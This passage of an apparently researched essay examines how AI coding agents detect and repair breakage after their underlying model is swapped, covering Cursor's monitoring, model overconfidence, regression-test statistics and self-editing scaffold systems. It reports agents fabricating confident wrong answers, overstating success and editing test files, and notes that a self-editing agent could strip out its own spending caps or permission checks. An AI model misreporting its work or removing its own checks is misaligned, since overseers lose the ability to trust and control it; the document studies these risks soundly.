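Fable 5.2 also makes it harder to adjust a scaffold during a conversation. If the scaffold changes the system prompt, the tool list or earlier messages and then sends the old reasoning back, the server returns an error. The same error can occur when a conversation moves from Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2. Cursor gives each model its own prompt and tools, which therefore conflicts with keeping the earlier reasoning. The developer can tell the server to drop the affected reasoning, but Anthropic recommends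 this only as a temporary measure because it can increase output tokens.

### How Cursor finds and repairs regressions

Cursor's developers do not expect tests before release to catch every problem, so they also compare different versions of the scaffold on real users. One measure, the "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's code changes that remain in the user's project after a set time. The developers also use a language model to classify whether the user was satisfied, based on their next message. Signs include moving on to another feature, which suggests satisfaction, and pasting in an error report, which suggests a problem. Both measures can detect silent failures, but they are indirect, since users sometimes keep poor code or remove good code because they changed their minds.

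Tool errors provide an earlier warning. A failed call stays in the conversation even after the model corrects it, where it wastes tokens and can worsen later decisions. Cursor treats every unknown error as a bug in its scaffold and alerts engineers when the rate of unknown errors for any tool exceeds a fixed limit. It sorts expected errors by cause, such as invalid arguments, timeouts and failures at an outside provider.

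Expected errors need a different kind of alert because some of them are normal. A search may time out because the tool is slow, or because the project is huge and the model wrote an inefficient query. Cursor compares these errors with a baseline for each combination of tool and model, since models make mistakes at different rates.

Comparing each model's error rate with its own baseline can reveal problems that the overall rate hides. Suppose one model makes 90% of edit calls and gets 1% of them wrong, while another makes the remaining 10% and gets 4% wrong. The overall error rate is 1.3%. If a change to the scaffold doubles the second model's error rate to 8%, the overall rate rises only to 1.7%, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation.

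Cursor automates part of the repair work. Once a week, an agent searches the company's logs for problems that are new or have recently become more common, investigates them, and opens or updates tickets. Engineers then use other agents to start on many of the fixes at once. Heule and Katz say the team cut unexpected tool errors by a factor of ten during a focused effort earlier in the year, and brought every tool to at least 99% reliability, and often to 99.9%.

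Small differences in reliability add up over long jobs, but Cursor doesn't report how much this improved users' results or how many of the automatically started fixes its engineers had to correct or reject.

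## Whether an unattended agent could detect the breakage

Cursor uses alerts, user feedback and a team of engineers to find faults after a model change. An agent that nobody maintains has only the data that passes through its own scaffold, such as error codes, rejected tool calls, token counts and the results of its jobs. If a host or a fallback rule has replaced the model, a few lines of ordinary code could detect some of the damage, but other losses would be hard to confirm even with months of records.

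### What an agent could observe

An API error is the easiest sign of breakage to detect. When a request to a retired model returns a 404 error, the scaffold can identify the problem without data on past performance. Ordinary code has to handle this check, because no working model is left to interpret the error.

A rejected tool call is almost as easy to notice. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) put single faults into the tools that six models used for 24 multi-step tasks. In one condition, the tool rejected a parameter name as unknown, much as a scaffold would if a new model used names from its own training. The models treated this as a problem in 91.2% of trials, and it added 1.85 steps on average.

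A higher rate of rejected calls is better evidence of breakage than a single rejection, since the old model presumably made mistakes too. To detect the increase, the scaffold needs the old rate and a count of every failed attempt. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), OpenAI's agent library turns a tool error into a message to the model, while Google's has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. If the log keeps only the final attempt, a rise in failures won't show up.

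Longer runs can also be a sign of failure. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 releases of the coding agent Qwen Code with one fixed model. The agent used an average of about 698,000 tokens on tasks it failed and about 259,000 on tasks it solved. But token use can change without any loss of quality. For example, one release used 52% more tokens than its predecessor and solved the same share of tasks. A broken agent can also use fewer tokens, for example if the scaffold treats a tool call it couldn't parse as a final answer and stops.

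Retry counts miss many silent failures. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models deliberately faulty tools in 2,100 runs. In 91% of cases where a tool returned incomplete or malformed data without an error, the agent repeated the call at most once.

A lower success rate is the most relevant signal, but to detect it the agent needs a record of earlier results and a way to tell whether a job succeeded. A good set of tests can show whether a program works, but many jobs, such as writing a report, have no such check.

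A change in how the agent works is easy to measure but hard to interpret. In one scaffold examined in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with the scaffold's edit tool, while GPT-5.5 made 0.5% that way and 69.0% with Python scripts. A swap between these two models would be obvious almost immediately in a log of tool use, but the log wouldn't show whether the edits had become worse.

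| Signal | Needs a record of earlier performance? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| API error | No | The scaffold may hide it behind retries |
| Rejected call | Only to judge whether the rate has risen | Misses calls that are valid but wrong |
| More retries or tokens | Yes | Can change without any loss of quality |
| Lower success rate | Yes | Needs a reliable judge of success |
| Different way of working | Yes | Shows a change, which may be harmless |

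The success rate alone can hide a serious change. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 gave correct answers in 67.6% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 62.9%. But DeepSeek gave a confident wrong answer in 5.5% of runs and Haiku in 19.0%. A swap from DeepSeek to Haiku would lower the success rate by less than 5 points but more than triple the rate of confident wrong answers, which could mislead someone.

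### Diagnosis through a faulty interface

If the agent investigates a problem itself, the new model has to work through the interface that may be broken. For example, if the tool-call parser misses the new model's calls, a request to read the error log never runs. In Kraishan's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls into its ordinary messages in an average of 1.8 turns per trial, and none of those calls ran.

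The new model also has no experience of how the old one behaved. Kraishan's faults each occurred once, after which the tool worked normally, so the model could compare the fault with normal behavior. After a swap, a mismatch is present from the first call, so a tool that rejects half of the model's calls may just seem difficult to use.

The model may not detect a swap, because its prompt contains no record of one. A scaffold could store the name of the model behind each reply, where the server supplies it, and note the date of any change. This would separate runs before the swap from runs after it, though it wouldn't reveal a fault.

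Ordinary code can do some of the checking more reliably than a model. Kaynar and colleagues first asked a language model whether an agent's final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones. They then wrote code to check whether the values in the answer appeared in any tool's output, and to recalculate totals from the retrieved data. With the complete monitor, which also included a model that watched the run and gave advice, confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% of runs to 10.8%.

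That monitor used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents it supervised. An unattended agent might have only the replacement model to monitor it. The checks in code would still run, but they can't detect every problem. If a tool returns a wrong number and the agent repeats it, the check passes because the number appears in the tool's output.

### Whether models can judge their own work

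Without an outside test of success, the agent could ask the model whether each job went well. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 difficult software tasks. After an agent wrote a patch, a second agent built on the same model read it and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
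|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

An agent that relied on these estimates could get the direction of a change wrong. Replacing Claude with Gemini would raise its average estimate from 61% to 77% but lower its actual success rate from 27% to 22%.

Constant overconfidence would be manageable if the estimates were higher for good patches than for bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. The three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 when they reviewed finished patches, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

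Estimates partway through a run were also uninformative. Confidence usually fell as Claude and GPT worked, but it fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs, and the averages for the two stayed within 5 points of each other. If p is the true success rate and c₁ and c₀ are the average estimates for successes and failures, then

average estimate = c₀ + p(c₁ − c₀)

If c₁ and c₀ differ by 5 points, a drop in the success rate from 60% to 20% would lower the average estimate by only 2 points.

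Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points but didn't eliminate it. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

Newer models have the same problem. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their own programs by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol rated some of its programs in the mid-90s when they scored below 50%.

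*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests a reason for this overconfidence. In business software, a misspelled field name produces an error that the agent can correct, but a poor business decision usually produces no error. The agent in that study almost always reported success, even when its solution was wrong. Training on code that either runs or fails may teach models to treat a task as finished once the program runs. If so, an agent is most likely to miss the silent failures that a swap can cause.

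### Telling a broken tool from a hard task

An unattended agent has to detect that a job has failed and then work out whether the fault lies in its tools, the new model or the job itself.

Models are good at recognising a fault when the tool returns an explicit error. The models Kraishan tested treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of such trials, but in only 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly, so some of the 58.8% were probably false alarms. Adding an instruction to check each result made no measurable difference, although Kraishan tested this on only one pair of models.

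Kaynar and colleagues similarly found that agents usually admitted they couldn't finish the job when a tool denied access outright, but gave a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of runs when the tool returned only part of the data. In one example, an agent added up half the rows in a table and reported the result as total revenue.

Both experiments broke the tools but didn't change the models, so they don't reproduce a swap exactly. The closest match is probably the rejected parameter name, which models usually detect. The quiet faults resemble a scaffold ignoring part of a call and reporting success, as could happen if a tolerant edit tool discarded a second edit.

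Agents also misjudge what a failure means. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a test of agents with many interdependent tools, found that models often gave up after a temporary tool error, most noticeably GPT-5. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents doing machine-learning research blamed poor results on their settings or too little training time and rarely questioned the method. One agent described its system as "in strong state" when it was scoring about 17 and the baseline scored 3,395.

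In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), models that had failed a task did much better after a hint describing what was wrong with the tools. The paper concludes that the main bottleneck is diagnosis rather than recovery. This fits the earlier finding that models can often repair a mistake within a run once the scaffold reports it clearly.

Detailed logs can provide some of the same information. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that traces failed runs to faults in the scaffold. In a test on 80 runs labelled by humans, the system identified the step responsible for the failure in 55.0% of cases with ordinary logs, and in 85.0% with logs that linked each step to earlier steps and to the relevant scaffold code. The scaffold was at fault in all 80 runs, so the test doesn't show whether the system could distinguish a bad scaffold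 from a weak model.

The obvious symptom can also suggest the wrong repair. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) assigned each failure to a stage of the tool-calling process and then repaired that stage. This fixed 72.4% of the failed cases but wasn't enough for the rest.

A controlled comparison would be more reliable. *CARE* (2026), which describes customer-service agents in commercial use, recommends replaying a failed case while changing only the model, only the instructions or only the tools. If none of these isolates the cause, the case stays labelled "unknown". But after a vendor retires a model, an agent can no longer run the same job with the old model, which is the most useful comparison. It can only consult stored results, unless the old model had open weights and the operator kept a copy.

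### Regression suites for model changes

A regression suite lets an agent compare models without relying on the new model's evaluation of its own work. The agent has to run the suite while the old model is still available and again after a swap. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running the suite automatically whenever the provider, model version or prompt changes. A scaffold that records model names could start the tests without a person.

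Research on such tests began with simpler applications. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) used five OpenAI models to classify online comments as toxic or harmless. They treated each pair of models as a possible update and tested four prompts on two sets of comments. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of these cases. One update lowered accuracy by an average of 16.8% on discussions from the software site GitHub but raised it by 11.8% on general comments, so testing on the wrong kind of comments could have led to the opposite conclusion.

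Even an update that improves the overall score usually breaks something. Across the updates, 10.9% of individual answers changed from right to wrong. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend measuring groups of related cases, which they call slices, because a single case changes too easily and an overall average can hide a serious loss in one group. For an agent, useful slices might be jobs that edit files or jobs that need several tools. *CASPER* (2026) proposes an automated way to find slices, which would matter for an agent with nobody to sort its tests.

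Conventional software tests can miss a drop in an agent's quality. Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced several losses of quality in Qwen Code to particular code changes, all of which had passed the project's automated checks. Most agents of this kind also update themselves or press the user to update. An unattended agent might therefore receive a new scaffold around the same time as a new model, and its records wouldn't show which one caused a drop in quality.

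Recorded runs can reduce the work of testing a new model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that replays some parts of an old run from a recording and executes the others again. An agent could use this approach to replay the tools' old results and run only the new model live. This would work only while the new model made the same tool calls as the old one, since the recording has no results for different calls. Chawla and Koul tested the software on six recorded failures, with simulated model replies.

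*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tries to get more information from each run by summarising the agent's behaviour, including which tools it used and how. In Bhardwaj's tests of his own product, this method detected 86% of the changes, while ordinary pass-or-fail tests detected none. It suits small prompt changes better than a model swap, because a new model will probably behave differently even when it does the job equally well. *AgentAssay* also has a more broadly useful feature, a third verdict of "inconclusive" for tests with too few runs to support a decision.

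### Variation without a swap

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary even when the model hasn't changed. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) reports sending identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each. With temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero, the number of different answers was about 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every answer was different. The study compared only wording, so many of the answers may have meant the same thing, but an agent still can't detect a swap by checking whether its output matches an old answer word for word.

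Agents vary in what they do as well as what they write. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task left the files, accounts and other data in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The figure ranged from 41.7% to 84.4% depending on the model. Pass-or-fail results are steadier, because different actions can lead to the same verdict. In the Qwen Code tests, two runs of the same task gave the same verdict 87.7% of the time.

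Even this much variation between runs can make equally good releases look different. The 35 releases solved between 23% and 39% of tasks, with no significant trend over time. Each release had 100 runs, two for each of 50 tasks. If two runs of the same task disagree 12.3% of the time, the standard deviation of a release's score is √(0.123 / 2 / 100), or about 2.5 points. The best and worst of 35 equally good releases would then differ by about 10 points on average. Some of the 16-point range therefore probably reflects real differences between releases, but much of it could be chance.

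### How many tasks a comparison needs

The size of the loss largely determines whether an agent can detect it. Suppose it compares separate runs from before and after a swap, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The usual approximation for the number of tasks needed on each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after.

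| Success rate before | Success rate after | Tasks needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | About 20 |
| 60% | 40% | About 95 |
| 60% | 50% | About 385 |
| 60% | 55% | About 1,530 |

An agent that does five jobs a day could confirm the fall to 20% in four days. It would need 11 weeks to confirm the fall to 50% and about ten months to confirm the fall to 55%, by which time the swap would have caused roughly 75 jobs to fail. These times also assume that the agent knows whether each job succeeded and that the jobs haven't become harder.

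A long record from before the swap reduces the number of new tasks needed. If the agent already knew the old success rate almost exactly, it would need about 190 new tasks to detect the fall from 60% to 50%. Running the same tasks before and after the swap also helps, because differences in difficulty between tasks no longer affect the comparison. If 15% of the tasks changed from success to failure and 5% changed the other way, about 155 tasks would be enough.

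Knowing when the model was swapped also helps. If an agent tested for a decline every week, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it would have about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the tests were independent. An agent that recorded the model's name could instead run one larger test when the name changed.

The alternative, running hundreds of stored tasks at once, is expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 385 runs would cost about $1,900 to $5,800. Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear would lower the cost. In his experiments, such a rule cut the number of runs by 78%.

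A small regression suite could catch the worst pairings of model and scaffold. Detecting the fall from 57% to 11% when Kimi K3 replaced Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands would take about 13 tasks with each model. A suite that small would usually miss losses of a few points, which are common when developers reuse an old prompt. Even after confirming a drop, the agent would have to try a different scaffold to find out whether the new model is weaker or the scaffold doesn't suit it.

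## Whether an agent could repair its own scaffold

When a tool call fails, an agent can try again within the same job, but the next job starts with the same fault. It can also rewrite its prompts, as PromptBridge does, but new wording won't fix a parser that looks for the wrong markers. Fixing such a fault permanently requires changing the scaffold's code, such as its tool schemas, parsers or control loop. The survey *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes changes to text that the model interprets from changes to tools, code and control logic.

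Since 2025, several research groups have built agents that edit scaffold code. The groups wanted to raise benchmark scores, not repair scaffolds after a model swap, but the two tasks involve much the same work.

### The improvement loop

Automated improvement keeps the model m fixed and searches for the scaffold h with the highest score:

h* = the scaffold h that maximises A(m, h)

If m is the target model and the search starts from the inherited scaffold, the result is an adapted scaffold, as defined for the transfer gap. The search works by trial and error. According to *DarwinX* (2026), many of these systems share one inner loop: run a batch of tasks, reflect on the results, propose a limited change, and test it on held-out tasks or check it for regressions.

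Suppose an agent's shell has no time limit, so some commands hang until the job ends. The software runs 50 test tasks and saves the logs. A coding agent reads them, finds the commands that never returned, and adds a 300-second limit to the shell tool. The software then reruns the tasks and keeps the new version only if it solves more of them.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair et al., 2026) used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to edit scaffolds. The software saves the code, scores and complete logs of every earlier version as files, which Claude Code searches with shell commands. A typical run tests about 60 versions over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. On Terminal-Bench 2, the best scaffold it found scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two hand-built scaffolds it started from. The search and the final test used the same 89 tasks, so this small lead may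 partly come from fitting the benchmark.

Complete logs helped the editor a great deal. On a text-classification problem, the median version scored 50.0% when the editor could read them and about 35% when it saw only code and scores. Adding written summaries to the code and scores made almost no difference. An agent that records only whether each job succeeded would therefore have much less information for repairing its scaffold.

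*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. The first version ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a shell and a tool that could only view or overwrite whole files. In each of 80 rounds, OpenAI's o1 read the logs of a failed task and proposed one improvement, and the agent implemented it. The agent added string replacement, the ability to view parts of a file, and a step that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best. Its score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. One run took about two weeks.

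The system keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code, and any of them can be the starting point for a later change. Without the archive, the system always built on the latest working version, and its final score was only 23.0%. Even in the full system, only 51.3% of new versions could still edit code. An agent that overwrote itself without a backup would have had a roughly even chance of losing the ability to undo the damage at each edit. Newer models probably break themselves less often.

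### Six bad edits in a row

Lee and colleagues published the editor's notes from a ten-round run on Terminal-Bench 2. The starting scaffold scored 64.4%. The first edit removed stray markers from the terminal output, added a rule for breaking out of loops, and added prompt instructions about cleaning up. The score fell to 58.9%. The second edit kept the new prompt but changed how the agent confirms that it has finished, and the score fell to 57.8%.

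The editor then noticed that both versions shared the new prompt and concluded that the cleanup instructions had led the agent to delete things it still needed. With the original prompt restored, the first edit's code changes scored 63.3%, about one task below the starting score. Three more edits, to the completion logic, the prompt and the waiting time between commands, also lowered the score. The seventh edit produced the best version in the run. It left all of this alone and added a description of the machine to the first prompt, including its files and installed programming languages.

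Each failed edit came with a plausible explanation. An agent that judged its edits by these explanations would have kept the first failed edit and lost 5.5 points.

When an agent tries many versions of its scaffold, the best score can also be misleading. If runs vary as much as in the Qwen Code tests, and each of 60 equally good versions attempts 50 tasks once, the best will score about 8 points above their average by chance. The agent should therefore retest the best version on tasks not used in the search, and keep the old scaffold if the lead disappears.

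### Improvement without scored tasks

An unattended agent may have no scored tasks. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tested ELITE, a method for this situation. The agent's model reads its own source code, lists seven weaknesses, and writes a separate fix for each. It then compares the fixes and combines those it judges compatible into a new version. Ordinary scripts check that the code compiles, has the required interfaces, and passes a short test of tool calling and the main loop. If the new version fails, the old one stays.

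The researchers compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine as a successor that guides its search by the results of whole branches of descendants. All three systems started from the same agent and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Method | Task runs during the search | Time | Cost | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified |
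|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | None | None | None | 60.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 810 | 43.2 hours | $45 | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 800 | 15.7 hours | $30 | 88.3% | 65.3% |
| ELITE | 0 | 4.9 hours | $8 | 85.6% | 73.3% |

The two Gödel machines searched on the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks that appear in the table, which probably explains why they gained so much there and almost nothing on SWE-bench Verified. ELITE's search used no results from either benchmark, so its gains on both are more convincing.

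Without the scripts, ELITE's score on SWE-bench Verified fell to 51.3%, well below the starting agent's. The scripts don't guarantee progress, though. In one run, the software accepted five new versions in ten rounds, and the score fell twice on the way from 60.0% to 86.7%.

It is less clear that this method would find damage from a model swap. ELITE looks for weaknesses in the source code, and a simple starting agent has many that any programmer would recognise. But code that suits one model and not another can look sound. For example, line numbers in a file viewer help most models and hinder Grok, but the viewer's source code doesn't show this.

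### Running an improved scaffold with other models

If an improved scaffold worked equally well with every model, an agent could repair its scaffold once and survive later swaps. Several of these studies tested their finished scaffolds with models not used in the search. The table includes results for which the papers give both scores.

| Benchmark and search model | Model run afterwards | Starting scaffold | Improved scaffold |
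|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Olympiad mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 nano | 23.0% | 31.7% |
| Olympiad mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 mini | 28.8% | 30.4% |
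| Olympiad mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.6% | 34.9% |

The first four rows come from the Darwin Gödel Machine. On SWE-bench, the improved scaffold helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet even more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the search. Switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the newer model barely changed the score with the starting scaffold (20.0% to 19.0%), which hid most of what the newer model could do, but raised it from 50.0% to 59.5% with the improved one.

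The results were very different on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The improved scaffold raised o3-mini's score from 14.2% to 30.7% but added only about one point for each Claude model. Zhang and colleagues cite this as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, but it seems better evidence that they don't, since nearly all of the benefit went to the model used to score the candidates. Perhaps the starting tools caused problems for o3-mini but not for the Claude models.

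The mathematics rows come from Lee and colleagues, who report an average gain of 4.7 points across "five held-out models". One of the five, GPT-OSS-20B, was the model they used to select the scaffold, but the four new models still gained about 5 points on average. But the scaffold only finds similar solved problems and puts them in the prompt. The model calls no tools, so the test doesn't cover schemas or parsers. A standard text-search method also gained 3.4 points, so most of the improvement came from having examples at all.

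Ren and colleagues swapped scaffolds between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Plus. When Qwen ran scaffolds built using DeepSeek, ELITE's beat those from both rival methods on all three benchmarks. When DeepSeek ran scaffolds built using Qwen, ELITE's came first or second. This shows that ELITE's changes transfer better than its rivals' do, but not how much performance a model loses by using a scaffold built with another model.

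Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for such uneven results in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*. They let three models improve their own scaffolds for eight programming languages and found that many of the changes corrected the model's own bad habits, such as editing test files or submitting code that doesn't compile. For several languages, the saved notes of every model except GPT-5-mini began with a rule against editing test files. GPT-5-mini's notes had no such rule, apparently because it rarely made that mistake. A scaffold improved by one model can therefore contain many corrections that the next model doesn't need and lack the ones it does. Yang and colleagues tested transfer only between programming languages, not between models. A scaffold made for another language helped in 18 of 20 cases, but usually less than one made for the language itself.

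### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have tested whether an agent can repair its scaffold after its model has been replaced. The transfer tests swap the model but keep the scaffold fixed. The self-improvement tests let the model edit the scaffold, but they start from a minimal or general scaffold rather than one tuned to a different model.

The closest result is probably from Ren and colleagues, who gave Claude Opus 5.5 the existing mini-SWE-agent scaffold and let it make changes with ELITE. Its score on the SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 71.7% to 83.3% over ten rounds. The model improved a scaffold that other people had written, but mini-SWE-agent works with many models and nothing in it was broken. Some official safety evaluations also test whether agents can set up software to run a model, a related skill that doesn't involve diagnosing a poorly matched scaffold.

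A direct test would tune a scaffold to a source model, swap in the target, and let the target make repairs. The useful measure would be

share repaired = [A(target, repaired) − A(target, inherited)] / [A(target, adapted) − A(target, inherited)]

where human engineers produce the adapted scaffold. In the earlier example, the new model completed 52 tasks with the inherited scaffold and 63 with a retuned one. If its own repairs brought it to 58, it would have closed 6 of the 11 points, or 55%. As with any transfer gap, the source model should run in the repaired scaffold too.

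### What the experiments supplied

Every system described here had help that an unattended agent may lack. Most worked on scored tasks, sometimes with more information than a real job provides. For example, when o1 diagnosed failures for the Darwin Gödel Machine, it could read the benchmark's hidden tests.

They also had a competent editor. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only in early 2026, when coding agents improved, and they tested it with just one editor. Yang and colleagues had each model edit its own scaffold, and GPT-5-mini gained little in any language. They attribute this to the model making few mistakes that a rule could correct, but poor editing could also explain it. This matters for an agent whose host has moved it to a cheaper model, because the cheaper model would have to make the repair itself.

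*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) shows that a small model can learn to edit its scaffold. After this training, an 8-billion-parameter model performed comparably to Meta-Harness on text classification. An operator who rents a hosted model usually can't train it this way.

The 810 task runs in the table above were cheap because they used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model. At the $4.66 per task that GPT-6 Astra cost in Pi, the same number of runs would cost about $3,800. An agent with a fixed monthly budget could spend all of it on repairs and have nothing left for its assigned work.

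Software that the agent cannot edit also helps, though less obviously. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol can change its prompt, tools and context handling, but a fixed layer calls the model, executes commands and records the run. *Raven* (2026) limits edits to four interfaces and leaves dispatch to a shared program. These limits are sensible because they keep a bad edit from stopping the experiment. After a model swap, however, the fault may lie in the layer the agent cannot edit. When Yang and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause, incompatibility with the model's interface, such as a field that the server rejects, accounted for only 1.0%. But their fixed layer already worked with all three models, and an inherited layer might not work with the new model.

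People also supplied knowledge about interfaces. The editor's instructions for the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot runs included warnings to nest parts of a tool schema correctly and to avoid certain fields, such as `minItems`. An agent switched to an unfamiliar vendor's model would have to learn such rules from error messages or documentation.

Finally, someone has to limit what the agent may change. If it can rewrite its control loop, it can also remove a spending cap or a permission check, and doing so might even raise its test scores. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with strict time limits and monitored the changes. If no human reviews the changes, the limits, the stored tests and the backup copy must all be kept where the agent can't modify them.

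### When no tool call gets through

If the parser misses every call, the agent can't open its own source code, so it can't start any of these methods. Restoring a backup won't help, because the backup contains the same parser. The first repair has to come from an ordinary program outside the agent.

On a self-hosted server, that program could try stored combinations of chat template and parser until a test request returned a correct call. It would have to change the template and parser together, as Wang and Sang found. Five of each would make 25 combinations. If a hosted model rejected a setting, the program could remove the setting named in the error message and try again. This is fairly safe for a sampling parameter, but removing forced tool choice could turn an obvious failure into a silent one.

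The model may also be able to help without calling a tool. A supervising program could send it the parser's source code and some unparsed replies in an ordinary message, ask for a corrected parser as text, and test that parser on the saved replies. This seems feasible for a capable model, but somebody would need to have written the supervising program before the swap.

### When a shell still works

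An agent with a working shell has a much better chance of repairing its scaffold, because it can read the source, edit it and run tests. Both the Darwin Gödel Machine and the agents in the study by Yang and colleagues started with little more than a shell. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* briefly describes Live-SWE-agent, which starts with only a shell and writes new tools while it works on a task.

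Qwen's calls to a file-reading tool that Goose lacks would be a good candidate for such a repair. An agent that found these errors in its log could add a small `read_file` tool that runs the equivalent shell command. It could then replay the failed calls to test the tool before using it in a real job. The new tool would fix only part of Qwen's trouble in Goose.

Adding a tool is also safer than replacing one, since everything that worked before still works. The only successful change among the first seven in the Meta-Harness run was also a pure addition. Yang and colleagues test each edit before it takes effect and keep the previous contents if the edit is malformed, so a malformed one wastes a round but doesn't break the agent.

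The agent still needs permission to change its own files and a way to load the new code. The scaffold might have to restart to load it, in which case a separate program should restore the old version if the new one fails to start.

### When everything runs but the results are worse

An agent that still works has the tools to repair its scaffold but may not know what to fix. Stored tasks help even when there are too few to measure a small change in the success rate, because a mistake that the model makes repeatedly, such as submitting code without compiling it, can show up in 20 logs. Yang and colleagues used only 20 tasks per language to guide three rounds of edits, and most combinations of model and language improved on 50 new tasks.

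The agent should also be willing to make no change. *HERO* (2026) reran Meta-Harness with GPT-5 as the editor and 50 or 100 examples for diagnosis, with a rule to keep the original scaffold whenever no new version scored higher. After a swap, the original may be the best scaffold available, and the new model may be weaker. An agent that assumes the scaffold is at fault could put a lot of effort into edits that achieve nothing.

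If an agent has no scored tasks, ELITE's method is the best-supported option, though the agent would have no way to notice if an accepted edit made it worse. More checks of the code would help only a little. Mingbird, the scaffold for small models, has more than 600 automated tests. In *Mingbird* (2026), Wang and Huang report that an audit still found four defects, each close to something a test did check. The tests also run without a live model, so they couldn't reveal whether the scaffold works poorly with a new one.

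### Repair before the old model retires

Many of these difficulties disappear if the repair happens while the old model is still available. The old model can then make the edits while running in a scaffold known to work, and the new model only attempts the test tasks. Existing systems separate these two roles. Lee and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write scaffolds for GPT-OSS models, and in the Polyglot runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited while o3-mini solved the exercises.

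An agent that learned of its model's shutdown date could save that model's results on a set of tasks and copy its own scaffold. It would run the new model in the copy, have the old model read the logs and edit the copy, and then repeat the process. Finally, it would test the original and edited scaffolds on unused tasks to choose between them. Anthropic's 60 days of notice would be long enough even for a two-week search.

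The old model might make changes that suit its own habits, such as choosing the edit format it handles best. Testing every change with the new model limits this risk. If the old model is open-weight, the operator can keep using it as an editor indefinitely. Either way, someone has to set up the trigger, the tasks and the budget in advance, so an abandoned agent can repair its scaffold this way only if its developers planned for it.

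### Scaffolds that need less repair

Developers can also build a scaffold with fewer parts that depend on one model. Plain shell commands are an obvious choice because nearly every coding model has learned to write them, and the scaffold then needs only one simple tool. Polar's untrained Qwen model did about as well with Pi's four basic tools as with its native scaffold.

Simpler scaffolds can perform worse, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% in the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting scaffold, which had only a shell and a crude file editor, and better tools and workflow tripled that score. Very small models often produced no files in mini-SWE-agent. A reasonable compromise is to use the better tools and keep the shell as a fallback.

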